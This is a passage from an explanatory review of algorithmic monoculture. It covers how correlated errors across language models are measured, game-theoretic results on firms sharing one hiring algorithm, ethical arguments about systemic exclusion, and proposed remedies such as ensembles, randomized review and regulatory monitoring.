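Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently detailed baseline can explain away any agreement between models. With three models, for example, there are eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers. If an analyst sorts the questions into eight types, one for each pattern, every model's result is certain within each type, so no correlation is left to explain. Monoculture therefore shows up almost everywhere under a baseline that ignores difficulty, but never under one that includes enough kinds of difficulty. The analyst has to decide which agreement to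 count as normal, because the data don't determine it.

Toups and colleagues chose independence as the baseline to stay neutral about difficulty, which depends on who is attempting the task. But leaving difficulty out amounts to assuming that all cases are equally hard, which is not neutral either. The better baseline depends on the purpose. A simple count of the people whom every system fails is appropriate for measuring harm, because they are equally badly off whatever the reason. Deciding whether a different model would help requires accounting for difficulty, because a different model won't succeed on a case that is hard for all of them.

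Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the Helm models were independent or too alike for the test to work. The Hugging Face results were clearer. Those models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and model families, and strengths in particular subjects did not explain the clusters. They concluded that some of the dependence among the Hugging Face models is real. This is better evidence that related models share errors than that separate developers' models converge on the same errors.

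The way researchers measure error can inflate agreement too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no questions. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 by this measure, so the 0.77 is hard to interpret.

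### What remains after allowing for difficulty

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were. After accounting for this, the models still agreed more than expected, by about 14% of the maximum possible. But the baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so hard questions probably account for part of the excess.

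Tieman and Markou also found a possible way to identify models that fail more independently. They collected the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to detect patterns shared by two models' writing. After they corrected for how often each character appeared, the pairs with the least similar writing had about half the excess agreement of the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167). Similarity in meaning made almost no difference.

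Questions with numerical answers avoid the problem of tempting options. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59. Errors were not detectably more alike within model families than between them, which does not fit well with the importance of model families on Hugging Face. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the correlation. Similar training text or the questions themselves could explain it.

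More capable models may make more similar errors, which would leave buyers with less variety. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used models to judge which of two responses was better. Leading models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. The leading models were more accurate, and perhaps the errors they still make are on harder cases that other good models also get wrong.

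Some of the shared patterns are trivial. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that the largest one across 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, which depended on a single very small model. After allowing for this, Ali found only a marginal excess, which came from that small model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

Whatever the cause, shared errors limit what a buyer gains by consulting several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models outvoting better ones may explain part of that gap. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions,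 but majority voting did not always select it.

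## Is relying on one model worse than relying on many, and what would reduce the harm?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing a model does not necessarily improve firms' collective decisions, even if the model is more accurate than anything they would use separately. This holds even when the model works as designed and nothing unexpected happens.

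In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that both can use. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. A candidate is worth the same to either firm and accepts the first offer. The human evaluators are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

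The theorem requires two conditions. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because that rival more often leaves a good candidate available. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer regardless of what the other does. Yet the combined quality of their hires would be higher if both firms kept their human evaluators.

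### An example with three candidates

Suppose three people apply and only one is good. A human evaluator ranks the good candidate first 55% of the time, and the algorithm does so 65% of the time. When the good candidate isn't ranked first, second and third place are equally likely. The two weak candidates are interchangeable.

If both firms adopt the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list. They get the good candidate when the algorithm ranks that person first or second, which happens 65% + 17.5% = 82.5% of the time.

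If both firms use human evaluators, the firm that hires first gets the good candidate 55% of the time and a weak one the other 45%. After a wrong first hire, the second firm gets the good candidate if its own evaluator ranked that candidate first (55%), or second behind the person already hired (22.5% × ½ = 11.25%), for a total of 66.25%. The chance that one of the two firms hires the good candidate is therefore 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.6625 = 84.8%. Separate evaluators do better than a shared list because, with a shared list, the second firm gets the good candidate only half the time after a wrong first hire.

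The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the good candidate, averaged over hiring first and hiring second. For example, a firm using a human against a rival using the algorithm gets (0.55 + 0.35 × 0.6625) ÷ 2 = 39.1%. A firm using the algorithm against a rival using a human gets (0.65 + 0.45 × 0.7375) ÷ 2 = 49.1%, where 73.75% is the algorithm's chance of success after the rival hires a weak candidate.

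| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses a human |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 41.25% | 49.1% |
| Firm uses a human | 39.1% | 42.4% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it, and each ends up with 41.25% when it could have had 42.4%. The best total, 88.2%, comes from one firm using the algorithm and the other using a human evaluator, but the firm with the human evaluator would gain by switching.

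This only happens when the algorithm is moderately better than the humans, which with these numbers means ranking the good candidate first between 61.3% and 69.6% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival has adopted the algorithm does better by keeping its human evaluator, so competition preserves some variety. Above it, two firms that share the algorithm hire better than two firms with separate human evaluators.

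### How large can the loss be?

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that the best total value firms could achieve is at most twice the total they reach when no firm can gain by changing its source of advice while the others keep theirs. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg worked on the 2021 theorem.) The bound holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private sources. Economists call the ratio of the two totals the price of anarchy, and in the example above it is 88.2 ÷ 82.5 = 1.07.

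The proof divides the people whom firms would hire in the best arrangement into two groups. In the actual outcome, firms that choose earlier hire the first group, so their value counts towards the actual total. People in the second group are still available when their firm's turn comes, so that firm could do at least as well on average, by changing its source, as it would by hiring them. Since no firm wants to change, the actual total must be at least the value of the second group. One of the groups holds at least half of the best total, so the firms cannot lose more than half.

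The bound requires every source to be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one, given where it places everyone else. A source biased against some applicants can break this condition. If the right order is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the bound becomes:

price of anarchy ≤ 1 + 1 ÷ (1 − δ)²

With δ = 0.5, the wrong order can be twice as likely as the right one, and the limit rises to 5. With no restriction on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

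Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets of this kind. That is a generous reading, because under their result firms could still lose up to half the achievable value, and they construct a case that comes arbitrarily close to that limit. It is reassuring that the limit does not rise as more firms join. However, the comparison covers only the sources that firms can actually choose. If every vendor resells the same model, the limit still holds, but it excludes whatever firms lose because nobody offers an alternative.

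### The case against excluding the same people everywhere

Total value can be high even when the same applicants lose out everywhere. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces may be foolish, but other applicants can go elsewhere. When one algorithm replaces thousands of managers, applicants face the same quirks at every firm. Creel and Hellman think even a sensible rule can exclude people from too many opportunities if everyone applies it. Serving the employers' aims gives a sensible rule some justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks.

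Kathleen Creel, who also worked on the 2022 experiments and the pymetrics study, develops the argument in an unpublished manuscript. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe it as contractualist, meaning that an arrangement is judged by whether the people who bear its burdens could reasonably reject it. Creel argues that people screened out by every employer's software could reject monoculture if a feasible, low-cost alternative would reduce such exclusion without just shifting it to others.

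Bommasani and colleagues made a different argument in 2022, based on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that members of a just society must be able to relate to one another as equals. Employers may rank applicants, and often agree, but one ranking should not govern a whole sector so completely that some people cannot work at all. On this account, being refused one job or loan is not an injustice. Being refused all of them, or perhaps most, is a serious harm because people shut out of work, education or credit cannot take part in society as equals.

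### Does monoculture leave more people out?

Hedden and Raghavan think these arguments overlook how hiring works, although Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 theorem and does not consider monoculture harmless. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If they do share one, someone who just misses out at the first firm is the next firm's top choice. Monoculture therefore changes who is left out, but not how many. The intuition that it leaves more people out comes from imagining that each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, which amounts to assuming that polyculture creates more jobs.

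They similarly argue that whether monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole group depends on what the algorithms are like. If each has an extreme bias against some group, sharing one guarantees that a group is shut out, but if none does, sharing one guarantees that no group is. One algorithm seems more likely to be biased against a group than 90 algorithms are to all share that bias, but under polyculture, people can lose out without any algorithm ranking them near the bottom. For example, someone whom every algorithm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite.

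The fixed-jobs reply also changes how to interpret the measured rates of systemic rejection. Pymetrics had no preset limit on how many applications it could recommend. Recommended applicants still had to go through the employer's own selection, so rejection by every model is not the same as unemployment. Creel counts people as excluded when no human considers them, while Hedden and Raghavan count those who end up without a job. An alternative to monoculture can reduce exclusion by Creel's measure, but by Hedden and Raghavan's it can only shift exclusion to other people, so it fails the condition in Creel's argument.

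Even with a fixed number of jobs, it matters whether the same people are unemployed year after year. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* cites evidence that long unemployment makes later interviews less likely, so it is probably less harmful for ten people to lose a year of work each than for one person to lose ten. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to new credentials and recent performance, and that a polyculture which combines information well might also reject the same people every year. Both points are sound, but they come from small invented examples. Neither side has data showing which system spreads unemployment more evenly.

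### When nobody else gets the opportunity

Hedden and Raghavan extend their reply to lending and college admissions, where money and places are roughly fixed, and leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. The reply does not apply to diagnosis, because when software misses a tumour, no other patient receives a correct diagnosis as a result.

Suppose 10,000 people with a tumour each visit two clinics, and each clinic's software misses 5% of tumours. If the errors are independent, both clinics miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or 25 people. If the clinics use the same model on the same scan, both miss the same 500 people. With models from separate vendors, the number would probably fall between 25 and 500. Fraud checks are similar, because when a shared model locks an honest customer out of every bank, no other customer gains an account.

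In financial markets, one firm's mistake can also make another's more costly. If many banks' models underestimate the same risk, the banks may buy the same assets and later try to sell them at the same time, which drives the price down for all of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' converging methods of credit assessment had already "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed". Bommasani and colleagues note that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, shared their concern about many systems depending on a few foundation models.

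### Lost information and too little exploration

Hedden and Raghavan take two other objections more seriously, and both concern what a society learns. The first is that a shared algorithm wastes information, because many imperfect judgments together contain more information than one judgment of the same quality. They cite a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in which each firm's score for a candidate is the candidate's true value plus random noise. As the number of independent algorithms grows, the market becomes almost certain to hire only the best people, provided that very large errors are rare enough. If very large errors are common, hiring becomes close to random.

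The other objection is that a shared algorithm may stop exploring too soon. Suppose a good type of candidate does badly in the first few trials. An algorithm that always picks whatever looks best will stop choosing that type, so it will never get the results that would correct the error. If this happens one time in ten with a single shared record, it will happen with all three of three independent records only once in 1,000. Hedden and Raghavan prove a more general version for repeated choices between two options. Over a long enough period, groups that do not share results are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option.

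Firms cannot all employ the same person, so hiring forces some exploration even when they share an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring and found that separate algorithms still chose better people and produced better information than one shared algorithm of similar quality. The gap may be smaller in practice, because large platforms deliberately try uncertain options and users with varied tastes explore without meaning to.

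Their main answer to both objections is an ensemble, a single system that combines many algorithms. In another simulation with 1,000 candidates, they gave every firm the average of all the firms' independent estimates. This produced the best hires. Polyculture did slightly worse, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse still. In the exploration test, pooling the initial information led to much better hiring than polyculture, and left about as few candidates misjudged at the end as polyculture did.

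An ensemble improves little on its members if they make the same mistakes. It may also be expensive, because someone has to collect every firm's information. Hedden and Raghavan concede that combining the views of every hiring manager might defeat the purpose of automating the work.

Combining algorithms into one ensemble also gives everyone the same answer. In the tumour example, if every clinic uses a majority vote of three models with independent 5% error rates, the vote misses 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7% of tumours, compared with 5% for a single model. But visiting a second clinic doesn't help, because it gives the same result. If three clinics each used a different model, all three would miss a patient's tumour only 0.0125% of the time, though visiting all three would also produce more false alarms. Separate models are therefore better than an ensemble for people who can get several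 opinions, but not for those who get only one. An ensemble that everyone uses also remains a single point of failure if it goes offline.

### Changing how decisions are made

Creel prefers that individual firms randomize some decisions. Suppose 20 employers use the same screening software, and each has a person read a random 10% of the applications it rejects. Someone who applies to all 20 and is always rejected by the software would then have a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance of a person reading at least one of their applications. Each employer must draw its own sample, because if the vendor drew one sample for all its clients, the applicants left out would still be rejected everywhere. Randomizing also provides some of the missing exploration. However, it doesn't create jobs, and it reduces accuracy if firms pass over clearly better candidates. Adding random errors to medical diagnoses would be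 absurd, but a clinic could have a doctor review a random sample of negative scans.

Using several vendors would help to the extent that their models err on different cases, but the tests of separate developers' models suggest that their errors often overlap more than buyers expect. Hedden and Raghavan argue that incentives should limit monoculture, because firms profit from finding good candidates whom their competitors' algorithm overlooks. In the three-candidate example, this works while the algorithm is only slightly better than a human, but once its accuracy passes 61.3%, each firm prefers to share it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore doubt that one organisation acting alone can always fix the problem, and suggest that regulation may be necessary. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel and Hellman propose a ban on one company or its algorithm dominating a whole sector of hiring or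 lending. Such a ban could fail to prevent shared errors, since several companies can sell models with the same weaknesses.

A developer that serves many clients could also train models to fail on different people. Cohen and colleagues studied this for simple yes-or-no classifiers. One method starts with a learning procedure whose prediction about a given person rarely changes when the training sample changes but the random choices inside the procedure stay the same. Running the procedure k times on one sample, with new random choices each time, gives this limit:

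chance that all k models fail the person ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that one run is wrong about that person, which must be below one half, and ρ is the largest chance that changing the training sample alters the prediction. The limit holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of training samples. With q = 5%, ρ = 1% and three models, the chance of a joint failure is at most 0.8% for at least 90% of training samples.

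Such stability takes a lot of data, and the amount grows roughly with 1 ÷ ρ². Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to train each model on its own sample, which for three models takes only three times the data. Splitting an existing dataset instead can reduce some joint errors, but not those caused by a rare group missing from the whole dataset, because every part will lack that group too. Each model may also become less accurate. These mathematical results do not show how to make applications of one foundation model fail independently, because Cohen and colleagues leave models that share a pretrained component for future work.

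### Monitoring shared dependence

Regulators need to know which organizations depend on which models before they can decide where these measures are worthwhile. The hiring researchers recommend that agencies track how many employers rely on the same vendors and measure systemic rejection directly. Market share is a poor substitute because one company's models may differ from one another, and rival companies' models may reject the same people.

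Existing US data are badly suited to the task because large employers report the make-up of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in aggregate, so nobody can follow one applicant from employer to employer. Discrimination law also gives agencies little authority to act on behalf of people who have nothing in common except repeated rejection. The researchers suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, which often cover the same person's applications to many firms. If privacy rules prevent this, surveys of how long people search for work could give a rougher measure.

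They also ask legislators to consider giving independent researchers a legal right to hiring data, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does for large online platforms. Pymetrics shared its records voluntarily, and the researchers worry that their critical findings will make other vendors less willing to share theirs. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of hiring algorithms, but it leaves employers discretion over whether they are covered, which has limited its effect.

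Monitoring does not reduce harm by itself, but it costs less than breaking up a market or maintaining several models, and it can begin before anyone settles whether monoculture is bad overall. It would be most useful in medicine, fraud detection and finance, where the number of failures can rise. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an auditor can measure shared failures from systems' outputs alone. Linking one person's results across organisations without violating that person's privacy is harder.
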